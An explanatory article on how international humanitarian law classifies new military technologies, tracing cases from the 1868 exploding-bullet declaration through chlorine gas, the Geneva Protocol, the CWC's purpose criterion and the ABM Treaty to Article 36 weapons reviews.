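# How international law fits new technologies into existing weapons categories

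## What does it mean to put a new technology into a weapons category?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, restricts the weapons and tactics that parties to an armed conflict may use. It also protects people who take no part in the fighting, such as civilians and prisoners. Some of its rules apply to all weapons. Others apply only to a weapons category, which is a class of weapons that a legal text names or describes and subjects to a ban, a limit or a duty. Anti-personnel mines and poison are two such categories.

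When a new military technology appears, states can regulate it only under the rules that apply to every weapon, interpret an existing category to include it, or negotiate a new category. The choice affects how the weapon may be used in battle, and can also determine whether a government may stockpile it, whether a company may export it, and whether anyone outside the country may inspect for compliance.

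### How the law binds states

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war, regardless of who started it. *What is international humanitarian law?*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the UN Charter separately governs whether a state may go to war at all. Apart from a few peacetime duties, IHL applies only during an armed conflict, either between states or involving an organised armed group in fighting of some intensity, so it does not cover a riot. Its general rules therefore govern the use of a new weapon in war but barely restrict building, storing or selling it in peacetime.

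The law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, usually by ratification. Customary law, according to the ICRC's *Customary IHL*, comes from general practice that states accept as law. Practice alone is not enough, so an army that avoids a weapon because it is too expensive does not help create a customary rule against it. In principle a customary rule binds every state, and many also bind armed groups.

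Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains much of the modern law on conducting hostilities, illustrates how treaty and custom each create obligations. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, counted 174 parties to the Protocol, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The United States must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, because that rule is also custom. But it denies that the Protocol's ban on causing widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage has become custom, so it does not accept that ban.

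The treaties refer to "means" and "methods" of warfare. Means are weapons and the systems that launch and deliver them. Methods are the ways forces fight, including how they use their weapons. A howitzer is a means, while starving civilians is a method, which is unlawful whatever equipment the besieging army uses. A rule against a means prohibits all use of the object, while a rule against a method prohibits only certain uses of it. What counts as a weapon is less clear. Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, points out that the ICRC's guide for reviewing new weapons refers to "weapons of all types" but gives no general definition.

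### The rules that apply to every weapon

The 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1977 Protocols regulate weapons through general rules, and *Modern Weaponry and Warfare* observes that they ban no specific, easily identifiable weapon. The general rules apply to new weapons without any further agreement. The International Court of Justice took that view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check in advance whether using a new weapon would be unlawful.

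The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

These rules regulate conduct, but experts who met in Lucerne in 1974 disagreed about whether a weapon itself could fail the test before anyone misused it. Some held that the principle governed only how soldiers used a weapon. Others replied that certain weapons cannot be aimed accurately at a military target, whoever fires them. Three years later, Additional Protocol I adopted the idea that some weapons are inherently indiscriminate. Its Article 51(4) classes an attack as indiscriminate if it employs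 a means that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or one whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Watts gives the usual examples: the German V-1 flying bomb and the Scud missile for poor aim, and biological agents for effects that reproduce and spread. Because the test is whether a weapon "cannot" be directed, one that soldiers can aim properly in at least some circumstances will normally pass, and the legality of using it then depends on each attack.

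The unnecessary suffering rule protects combatants by forbidding weapons that injure them more than the military purpose requires. It goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Nobody disputes that the rule exists, but its meaning is disputed, partly because its wording has varied. The Brussels Declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which points to what the designer intended. The English translation of the 1899 Hague Regulations had "of a nature to cause", which points to what the weapon does. The 1907 translation went back to "calculated", although the official French text had not changed, and Additional Protocol I has "of a nature" again.

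In 1997 the ICRC tried to settle the argument with medical criteria. Its SIrUS Project (for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering") proposed four, and a weapon that met any one of them would count as causing unnecessary suffering. One was a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital. Another was an injury with no well-recognised and proven treatment. Governments objected to judging weapons by effects alone. They also objected to the data, because most patients in ICRC hospitals were civilians who had no military medic with them when they were wounded. By 2001 the ICRC had given the project up. The founders of the International Criminal Court met the same difficulty. They made breaking the rule against unnecessary suffering a war crime only for weapons listed in an annex, and states had still not produced the annex when Watts wrote in 2015. There is agreement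 only on a few extreme cases, such as poison, barbed weapons and fragments that X-rays cannot find.

The Martens Clause is even vaguer. It is named after Fyodor de Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. In cases that the new regulations did not cover, it kept populations and belligerents protected by principles drawn from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". According to Watts, Martens offered the clause to smaller European states, which feared that the regulations would restrict how they could resist invasion by a stronger army. It was not a response to new weapons, but it has since become the standard argument for filling gaps in the law, and several treaties include a modern version in their preambles.

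Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can ban a weapon by itself. On the strongest reading it can, because humanity and public conscience are legal standards that a weapon may breach. A government lawyer would then have to work out what the public conscience requires, which is troublingly similar to consulting opinion polls. On a narrower reading, the clause only confirms that other law continues to apply, so anyone who calls a weapon illegal must still find a treaty or customary rule against it. Some early experts treated the clause as a political statement with no legal force, while other lawyers use it to interpret ambiguous rules. Watts thinks the readings that give it no independent force probably prevail. If he is right, campaigners can cite the clause as a reason to ban a weapon, but the ban itself would still have to be negotiated.

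States like the general rules because they need no new consent and never go out of date. The rules also leave each government to judge its own weapons, and Watts finds it exceptionally difficult to predict whether states will agree that a weapon violates them, except in obvious cases.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States that want something more precise have often turned to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. Its framework convention covers matters such as scope, membership and amendment, while five separate protocols contain all the bans and limits on weapons. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists the protocols' subjects as fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

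A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest, so membership varies by protocol. In June 2024 UNODA counted 127 parties to the convention, 120 to the protocol on undetectable fragments and 98 to the protocol on explosive remnants of war.

The written procedure for adding a category looks easy. Under Article 8, reproduced in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), any party may propose a protocol on a kind of conventional weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, a conference must follow. The conference "may agree" on the new text, and Article 8 does not mention consensus.

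The veto comes from practice. Under Rule 34 of the review conferences' procedure, delegates must take decisions in accordance with Article 8, a formula that Disarmament Insight (2011) called somewhat circular. To settle the point, the committee preparing the 2001 review conference recommended a statement, recorded in a United Nations conference document, that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), written for the amended mines protocol, likewise refer decisions to "established practice under the Convention". A policy brief, *Majorities, Not Consensus*, recommends that the parties change the procedure. They could, but while the practice holds, a single objection would block that change too.

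*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. A government can therefore dislike a text and let it through, or object and block it however many others support it. In November 2026 a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The CCW had 128 parties, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes delegates replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" at 3:30 a.m. because Russia would not accept "negotiate".

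Working by consensus helps keep the militarily significant states in the negotiations, which matters because a ban that the main owners of a weapon reject may protect few people. But it also lets the most reluctant state determine how quickly talks progress. Frustrated majorities have sometimes taken negotiations elsewhere. States negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the mines conference allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed. For the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in March 2013. The Assembly adopted the treaty within days by 154 votes to 3. None of these treaties binds states that do not join.

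### One device, three routes

Suppose a company develops a hand grenade that throws out splinters of resin. The resin contains an iodine compound that makes the splinters visible on X-rays at first, but blood washes the iodine out, and after six hours the splinters no longer show up on a new X-ray. The CCW's Protocol I forbids the use of any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure by fragments that "escape detection by X-rays" in the human body.

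| Route | Use | Possession | Transfer | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules only | Unlawful if it breaches a general rule; each state judges | No limit | No specific limit | None |
| Existing category (Protocol I) | Banned for parties to the Protocol | No limit | No limit | None in the Protocol |
| New category | As negotiated | Can be banned | Can be banned | Can include reports or inspections |

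If only the general rules apply, the grenade is not inherently indiscriminate, because a soldier can throw it at other soldiers. The dispute would be over unnecessary suffering. Critics would argue that hiding splinters from a surgeon adds pain and infection without putting any more enemies out of action. The company would answer that resin is lighter than steel and that nobody designed the fading. That defence is stronger if the law condemns weapons "calculated to cause" needless suffering than if it condemns weapons "of a nature to cause" it. Two allied armies could review the same grenade and reach opposite results. The ICRC acknowledges in *New technologies and warfare* that applying old rules to a new technology may raise the question of whether the rules are clear enough.

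*An existing category.* Protocol I sets no time limit for detection, so it is unclear whether a splinter that was visible for six hours "escapes detection". A government that wants the ban to cover the grenade would argue that the ban exists so that surgeons can find what they must remove, and that wounded soldiers may wait hours for an operation. A government that wants to buy the grenade would reply that X-rays do detect these fragments. The company might also add a larger explosive charge and argue that blast rather than fragments is now the primary effect.

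Even if the broad reading were fully accepted, Protocol I would forbid only use. Other categories carry more prohibitions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and its definition is much more open-ended. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *New types of weapons need new forms of governance*, describes it as covering any biological agent without a peaceful justification, however futuristic. A new pathogen that fits the definition is subject to all of these prohibitions without further negotiation.

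If negotiators create a new category, they choose its consequences. They could forbid use and transfer, as the CCW protocol on blinding lasers does, or also forbid production and stockpiling and require regular reports, as the 1997 mines treaty does. The state where the company is based could block a text negotiated inside the CCW, or decline to join a treaty negotiated outside it and go on exporting.

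The negotiators would also have to write a definition. If they ban fragments that become invisible within 24 hours, the company can adjust the resin so that the fragments stay visible for 25. A ban on every munition that might leave a hard-to-find fragment in a wound would cover ordinary shells with plastic parts, giving the armies that own those shells a reason not to join the treaty.

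## What happened when new weapons did not match the words of older treaties?

Governments have faced the drafting problem raised by the resin grenade many times since 1868. Treaty wording tied to technical details, such as a projectile's weight or the container that holds a gas, has become outdated because engineers constantly change those details. Wording tied to the purpose for which someone holds a substance has lasted much better, though outsiders find it harder to check whether that purpose is allowed. Several governments have also broken rules whose meaning nobody seriously doubted.

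### The 400-gram limit

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet to use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had altered it so that it also exploded on soft tissue, and Tsar Alexander II proposed that states give it up. Sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg the following year. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) reports that historians disagree about how humanitarian the Tsar's motives were, since Russia also feared the cost of an arms race. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better technology to compensate. Its delegates objected that it was unwise to regulate future weapons before anyone knew what they would be like, and the Swedish delegation agreed that one could not prejudge the progress of science.

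The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* bars its parties, in wars among themselves, from using any projectile "of a weight below 400 grammes" that explodes or carries "fulminating or inflammable substances". The delegates reasoned that an ordinary rifle bullet usually disables the one soldier it hits, so adding an explosive charge does little but increase his suffering. They did not want to ban artillery shells, which can disable many soldiers at once, so they drew the line at 400 grams, a figure that Trobec calls arbitrary. A projectile's weight has little to do with the objection in the preamble, which is to arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men".

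Then armies found new targets for small explosive rounds, beginning with aircraft. Watts notes that draft rules for air warfare, written in 1922–23, allowed explosive projectiles "by or against aircraft" even for parties to the 1868 declaration. Armies later fielded 12.7 mm rounds that pierce light armour and injure the people inside, and 40 mm grenades have been common since the Vietnam War. All of these weigh less than the declaration's minimum, but other governments mostly did not protest. The declaration's last paragraph provided for a new understanding once somebody drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in weapons, but states stopped applying the limit without ever using that paragraph to revise it.

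A ban on exploding bullets did survive in some form as customary law, although lawyers disagree about its scope. The ICRC holds that custom forbids the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode inside the human body. The United States rejects this rule and seems to accept only a ban on projectiles designed specifically to explode inside the body. Watts thinks it safest to say that custom covers rounds designed or used to explode on contact with human tissue.

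Trobec offers a physical explanation for what is left. An ordinary bullet injures with the kinetic energy that its propellant gave it. An explosive bullet adds the energy of its explosion, and when both act on one person, each makes the other unnecessary. This would explain why nobody treats a grenade as unlawful, since a grenade injures by its explosion alone. The theory may be neater than the practice behind it, and the delegates of 1868 did not put it that way.

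A rule on bullets from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference has fared better. It bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" and gives examples, such as a hard envelope that leaves part of the core uncovered. The examples do not limit the ban. Britain resisted, arguing that its troops needed such bullets in colonial wars, but joined in 1907. The United States never joined, but has indicated that it would apply the rule in wars between states. When governments listed war crimes for the International Criminal Court, they included expanding bullets and left out explosive ones. But the text does not cover a bullet that causes an equally terrible wound in another way, such as by tumbling.

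### Chlorine from cylinders

The same conference adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, whose parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Armies had barely begun to develop gas shells, so the drafters had to guess how a future army would deliver gas, and they assumed it would use artillery. The United States did not join the declaration. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, observed that people had always called new weapons barbarous but had adopted them anyway.

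The text applied only to projectiles, and only to those with a single purpose, so a government could defend a gas shell that also scattered metal fragments. Nor did it cover gas released from cylinders. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas to French, Algerian, British and Canadian troops who had no protection. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* records that Germany had already tried chemical shells in October 1914 and January 1915 but found them ineffective. The switch to cylinders therefore had a military reason as well as a legal advantage.

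Four weeks later a British member of parliament asked whether any convention prohibited gas that did not come from a projectile. H. J. Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but added that the parties had "obviously" meant to prohibit spreading gas by any means (Hansard, 1915).

Tennant was interpreting the treaty by its purpose, while German lawyers preferred to read it literally. After the war they also denied that gas was "poison" under the Hague rules on land warfare, a term earlier commentators had usually associated with poisoned wells, food and arrows. They also claimed that France had used gas first and that Germany had only retaliated. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the others, because a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that answers an enemy's violation, and a government needs that excuse only if the rule applies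 to it.

Better drafting probably would not have kept gas out of the war. Historians have found no document that sets out exactly why Germany chose it. Watts cites estimates that the two sides had fired as many as 66 million gas shells by the war's end, even though the 1899 text did mention shells. A wider text would have helped by removing an excuse, but much less than a working ban would have. Later drafters still learned from the "sole object" problem. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers also covers weapons for which blinding is only one of several combat functions.

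### How the Geneva Protocol widened the words

The experts whom governments consulted after the war expected little from a new rule. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that in 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, concluded that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use. The French delegate René Viviani argued that the only way to stop armies using poison gas was to stop its manufacture. He thought this would be harder than stopping the manufacture of guns because of the chemicals involved, many of which industry also used. Officials now call such goods dual-use.

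At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, an expert subcommittee reported that states could neither supervise research into new gases nor restrict the manufacture of existing ones. It proposed banning the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that on the day of the report Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, overrode his own country's experts by introducing a resolution for a general ban, in words taken from the Versailles peace treaty. France then refused to ratify the Washington treaty because of its submarine rules, but the wording of the gas ban passed into the Geneva Protocol three years later.

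The Protocol forbids its parties to fight each other with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" or with "analogous liquids, materials or devices". The ban applies however the gas is delivered, so it covers cylinders and aircraft sprays as well as shells, including shells that also produce fragments. Mustard agent, commonly called mustard gas, is an oily liquid and counts as an analogous liquid. Poland suggested adding "bacteriological methods of warfare", and the conference agreed.

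The Protocol was narrow in other respects. It restricts use but not production or stockpiling. It binds the parties only "as between themselves", and many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it. For those states, the ban was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Most have since withdrawn these reservations, and Zanders counts 146 parties as of April 2025. Italy was already a party when it used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, even though the Protocol's wording covered that use.

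### Tear gas and herbicides

The phrase "other gases" led to a dispute over whether the Protocol covered gases meant to disable people briefly. The equally authentic French text has "ou similaires", meaning "or similar ones". Under the English wording, the ban covers tear gas simply because armies use it as a gas, but under the French wording a lawyer can question whether a gas whose effects last about ten minutes is similar to chlorine. Britain had declared in 1930 that the Protocol did cover tear gas.

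The question became urgent when the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous ...*, a history of the treaty, traces the dispute from 1966, when Hungary told the UN General Assembly that the Protocol prohibited both. The United States, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, replied that it did not apply to non-toxic gases or herbicides. The Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal made the main practical argument for a broad reading, that armies allowed to use non-lethal chemicals are more likely to escalate to lethal ones. She saw no inconsistency in letting the police keep tear gas, since controlling a riot is different from fighting a war.

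On 16 December 1969 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by 21 states, that treated the use of any chemical or biological agent in international armed conflict as contrary to international law. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) shows 80 votes in favour, 3 against (Australia, Portugal and the United States) and 36 abstentions. The American delegate argued that the Assembly should not interpret treaties by resolution, and a British minister held that only the Protocol's parties could interpret it. The count probably understates support for the broad reading, because France and many other abstainers shared it but objected to the resolution for other reasons.

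Two months later the British foreign secretary told parliament that Britain still interpreted the Protocol as covering tear gas, but not the modern agent CS, because CS was not harmful to people in the way older tear gases were. Japan also sided with the American view of riot-control agents and herbicides when it ratified in 1970.

The dispute held up ratification in Washington for years. Documents that the U.S. Department of State (1970) prepared for President Nixon show that the administration planned to tell the Senate how it read the Protocol, without formally notifying the other parties. Senators were unhappy. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, one draft resolution would have sent the question to the International Court of Justice and accepted its answer toward states that also accepted it. If the court found that the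 Protocol did not cover the agents, the United States would have sought a new treaty banning their use in war.

President Ford broke the deadlock in 1974 by keeping the narrow legal interpretation of the Protocol but renouncing, as national policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced the first use of riot-control agents, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners, countering attackers who screen themselves with civilians, and rescuing downed aircrews. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States became a party in 1975, fifty years after signing it.

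The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 put a similar compromise into treaty law. Article I(5) forbids parties to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare", while the definitions allow toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A state may therefore use tear gas against rioters at home but not in an assault on an enemy trench. Negotiators left "method of warfare" undefined. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted on keeping Ford's exceptions, and Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) notes that the United States still sees operational military roles for irritants. The convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognises that other law already prohibits their use as a method of warfare. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers harm to humans and animals but does not mention plants.

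### Are nuclear weapons poison?

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's advisory opinion of July 1996 is still the leading judicial discussion of a weapon that older treaties do not name, though it does not bind states.

When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, some states argued that existing categories already covered them. These states said that radiation sickens and kills people as poison does, so the 1899 gas declaration, the ban on "poison or poisoned weapons" in the 1907 Hague Regulations and the Geneva Protocol's phrase about analogous materials should all apply. The United States answered that these rules did not cover weapons designed to destroy by other means, even if they had toxic by-products. The court observed that the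 Hague Regulations do not define poison and that the Protocol does not explain "analogous", so it looked at how states had used the terms. It found that states had applied them to weapons whose "prime, or even exclusive, effect is to poison or asphyxiate", and that the parties had never treated them as referring to nuclear weapons. The court added that states had generally banned each kind of weapon of mass destruction by a specific treaty, and no such treaty prohibited the use of nuclear weapons everywhere.

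The court's reliance on a weapon's prime effect is open to criticism because it revived, through interpretation, something close to the "sole object" test that the drafters of 1925 had dropped. The court also relied on state practice, though states that own a weapon rarely describe it as already banned. In his dissent, Judge Weeramantry pointed to a 1954 Western armaments agreement that defined nuclear weapons partly by their capacity for "mass poisoning".

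The general rules applied to nuclear weapons even though the weapons did not fit an existing category. Most principles of IHL predate nuclear weapons, and the diplomatic conferences of 1949 and 1974–77 did not address these weapons. The court accepted that they differ from conventional arms in kind as well as in scale, but held that the principles applied because the principles' humanitarian character extends to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". No state had argued otherwise. In a passage that Watts quotes, the court noted that the newness of nuclear weapons "has been expressly rejected as an argument" against applying IHL to them.

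The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with IHL, but they had much more trouble deciding whether any use could. Attacks with such weapons seemed to the court "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules protecting civilians and combatants, though it did not have enough before it to judge the claim that a state could lawfully use a small, low-yield weapon in some circumstances. It concluded that use would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not say definitively whether use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried it with his casting vote. Three of the seven opponents thought the court should have declared every use unlawful.

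Supporters of a complete ban later created the missing legal category in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

League of Nations experts had meanwhile found a better answer to Viviani's problem than a list of gases. A treaty could prohibit using a chemical to kill soldiers but permit using the same chemical to disinfect water. The Trench finds the first complete version of this idea, now called the general purpose criterion, in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34. The conference failed, but the criterion reappeared forty years later.

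The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, for example, has an open-ended definition. Article I applies to biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including medical prevention and protection. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes a toxin that a laboratory designs using AI as well as one from a castor bean. The CWC treats toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them in the same way. They are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. According to ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*, the convention covers weapons that injure through a chemical's irritant or paralysing properties, among others, whether the chemical is a solid, a liquid or a gas.

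Chlorine shows how the test works. Suppose a town's waterworks treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre. It uses 100 kilograms a day, so a three-tonne stock lasts a month. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, but disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, and three tonnes is a reasonable amount for it. If the director orders 300 tonnes, which is more than eight years' supply, the claimed purpose no longer explains the quantity. There may be an innocent reason, such as a plan to supply the whole region, which the director can then explain. If an army unit takes one cylinder from the original stock and fits it with an impact fuse and tail fins, that cylinder is a chemical weapon despite the small quantity, because its intended purpose has changed.

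| What someone does with chlorine | 1899 declaration | 1925 Protocol | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires a shell that only spreads gas | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Opens cylinders upwind of enemy troops | Outside the literal text | Banned | Banned |
| Stores gas-filled bombs for a future war | No limit | No limit | Banned |
| Keeps a month's supply at a waterworks | No limit | No limit | Permitted |

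In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported on an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people whom they could name. Syria and Russia disputed the facts. Under the convention, no government could hope to defend such an attack by arguing that a cylinder is not a projectile or that chlorine has civilian uses.

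The CWC also contains lists, called schedules, which people often mistake for the definition. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and which factories inspectors visit routinely. Chlorine is not on any of them. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, were not listed at first either. In March 2018 somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was a chemical weapon under the general definition as soon as anyone made it to poison people, but the routine inspection rules did not cover it. In November 2019 the parties agreed by consensus to add four new entries to Schedule 1, the strictest list, the first such change since the convention took effect. The additions came into force in June 2020.

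Two months later the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found that the nerve agent in his blood resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The general definition still covered it without amendment.

The criterion's weakness is that purposes are hard to observe. The Soviet Union joined the BWC and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Article I prohibited this on any reading, but the BWC has no inspectors to detect violations. States can also interpret permitted purposes broadly. When Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, more than 120 hostages died, and Russia could call the operation law enforcement, which the CWC permits. CWC parties voted in 2021 that law enforcement does not justify the aerosol use of chemicals that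 act on the central nervous system. Disputes under a purpose-based definition are therefore about what somebody was doing with a substance, which is at least the question the drafters cared about.

### "Comparable in destructive effect"

In August 1948 a United Nations commission tried to define weapons of mass destruction in a way that would cover weapons that had not yet been developed. The definition included atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons named.

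The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction served to divide work between two UN bodies. One dealt with atomic energy, and the other, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, needed to know which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition prohibited nothing, but later treaties borrowed the term and attached duties to it. The most notable is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit. That treaty does not define the term, so the 1948 text is the natural place to look for a definition.

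The General Assembly reaffirmed the wording in 1977 and diplomats still cite it, but states have never agreed that a particular new technology falls under the future-weapons clause. Part of the difficulty is that a new weapon can be compared with either an atomic bomb, which destroys a city with blast and heat, or a chemical attack, which may kill a few dozen people and leave the buildings intact. The clause also gives nobody the authority to decide. From 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a general treaty against new kinds of weapons of mass destruction, but Western governments replied that they would rather negotiate about specific weapons once these could be identified. The subject is still on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but there is no treaty. American criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" separately, and prosecutors used that definition to charge one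 of the Boston Marathon bombers over a pressure-cooker bomb.

### "Other physical principles"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was an arms control agreement, so it limited what the two countries could build and deploy rather than how they could fight. It restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, on the theory that a side with good defences might be tempted to strike first. Article II defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

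The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. In a supplementary text, Agreed Statement D, they provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. They did not specify what either side could do with such systems in the meantime.

That omission became important after March 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing and development of systems based on new physical principles. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, supported this reading by arguing that the words "currently consisting of" limited the definition to 1972 technology, and so limited the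 ban in Article V too. He added that Statement D would have been pointless if the treaty had already covered future systems.

Defenders of the traditional reading, including Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, took "currently" to mean that the three components were only the ones in use at the time. They argued that the definition covered anything that served to stop missiles, so Article V banned space-based lasers along with every other space-based missile defence. Statement D was still needed because the treaty let each side keep a few fixed, land-based defences, and the statement prevented either side from deploying lasers there without a new agreement. This argument is better because it gives every clause a function, whereas Sofaer's reading would have let both sides test in space the kind of defence that the treaty existed to prevent. Senator Sam Nunn, who studied the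 record, concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional understanding.

The Reagan administration declared the broad reading legally justified but said it would keep the programme within the narrow reading for the time being. Congress then refused to fund tests that went further. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and this remained American policy until the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

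## How do states decide whether something is a weapon at all?

Defence ministry lawyers usually decide how the law applies to a new weapon before it enters service, often in secret, in a procedure named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Most of these decisions attract far less attention than the debate over the ABM Treaty, which American officials and senators held in public.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The Protocol does not define these terms or explain how to conduct a review. Goussac and Liivoja write in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that experts preparing the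 negotiations had already discussed laser beams, microwaves and "the automation of the battlefield". Some states wanted an international body to assess such weapons, but the idea won little support, so each state assesses its own.

The states outside the Protocol include India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, so it matters whether the duty is also customary. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives arguments on both sides. International courts sometimes treat very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and most states have joined the Protocol. But few of its parties are known to hold reviews, and the states outside it that do hold them avoid calling this a legal duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews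 without saying that custom requires them. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, also concludes that there is no customary duty.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews says the requirement arguably applies to every state, because no state may use illegal weapons. That ban gives governments a good reason to check their weapons, but they could obey it without a formal procedure. Buchan derives a limited duty from the customary obligation to respect IHL and ensure that others respect it. On his reading, every state must check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, but only Article 36 requires states to review weapons during research and development and to check them against all the international law that binds the state.

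### From first study to approval

The Protocol leaves the choice of reviewer to each state. The ICRC thinks Article 36 implies a standing mechanism, and most states that have one place it under the defence ministry. Buchan would also accept a temporary committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Reviewers must be able to understand test results and medical data, which in practice means consulting engineers and doctors.

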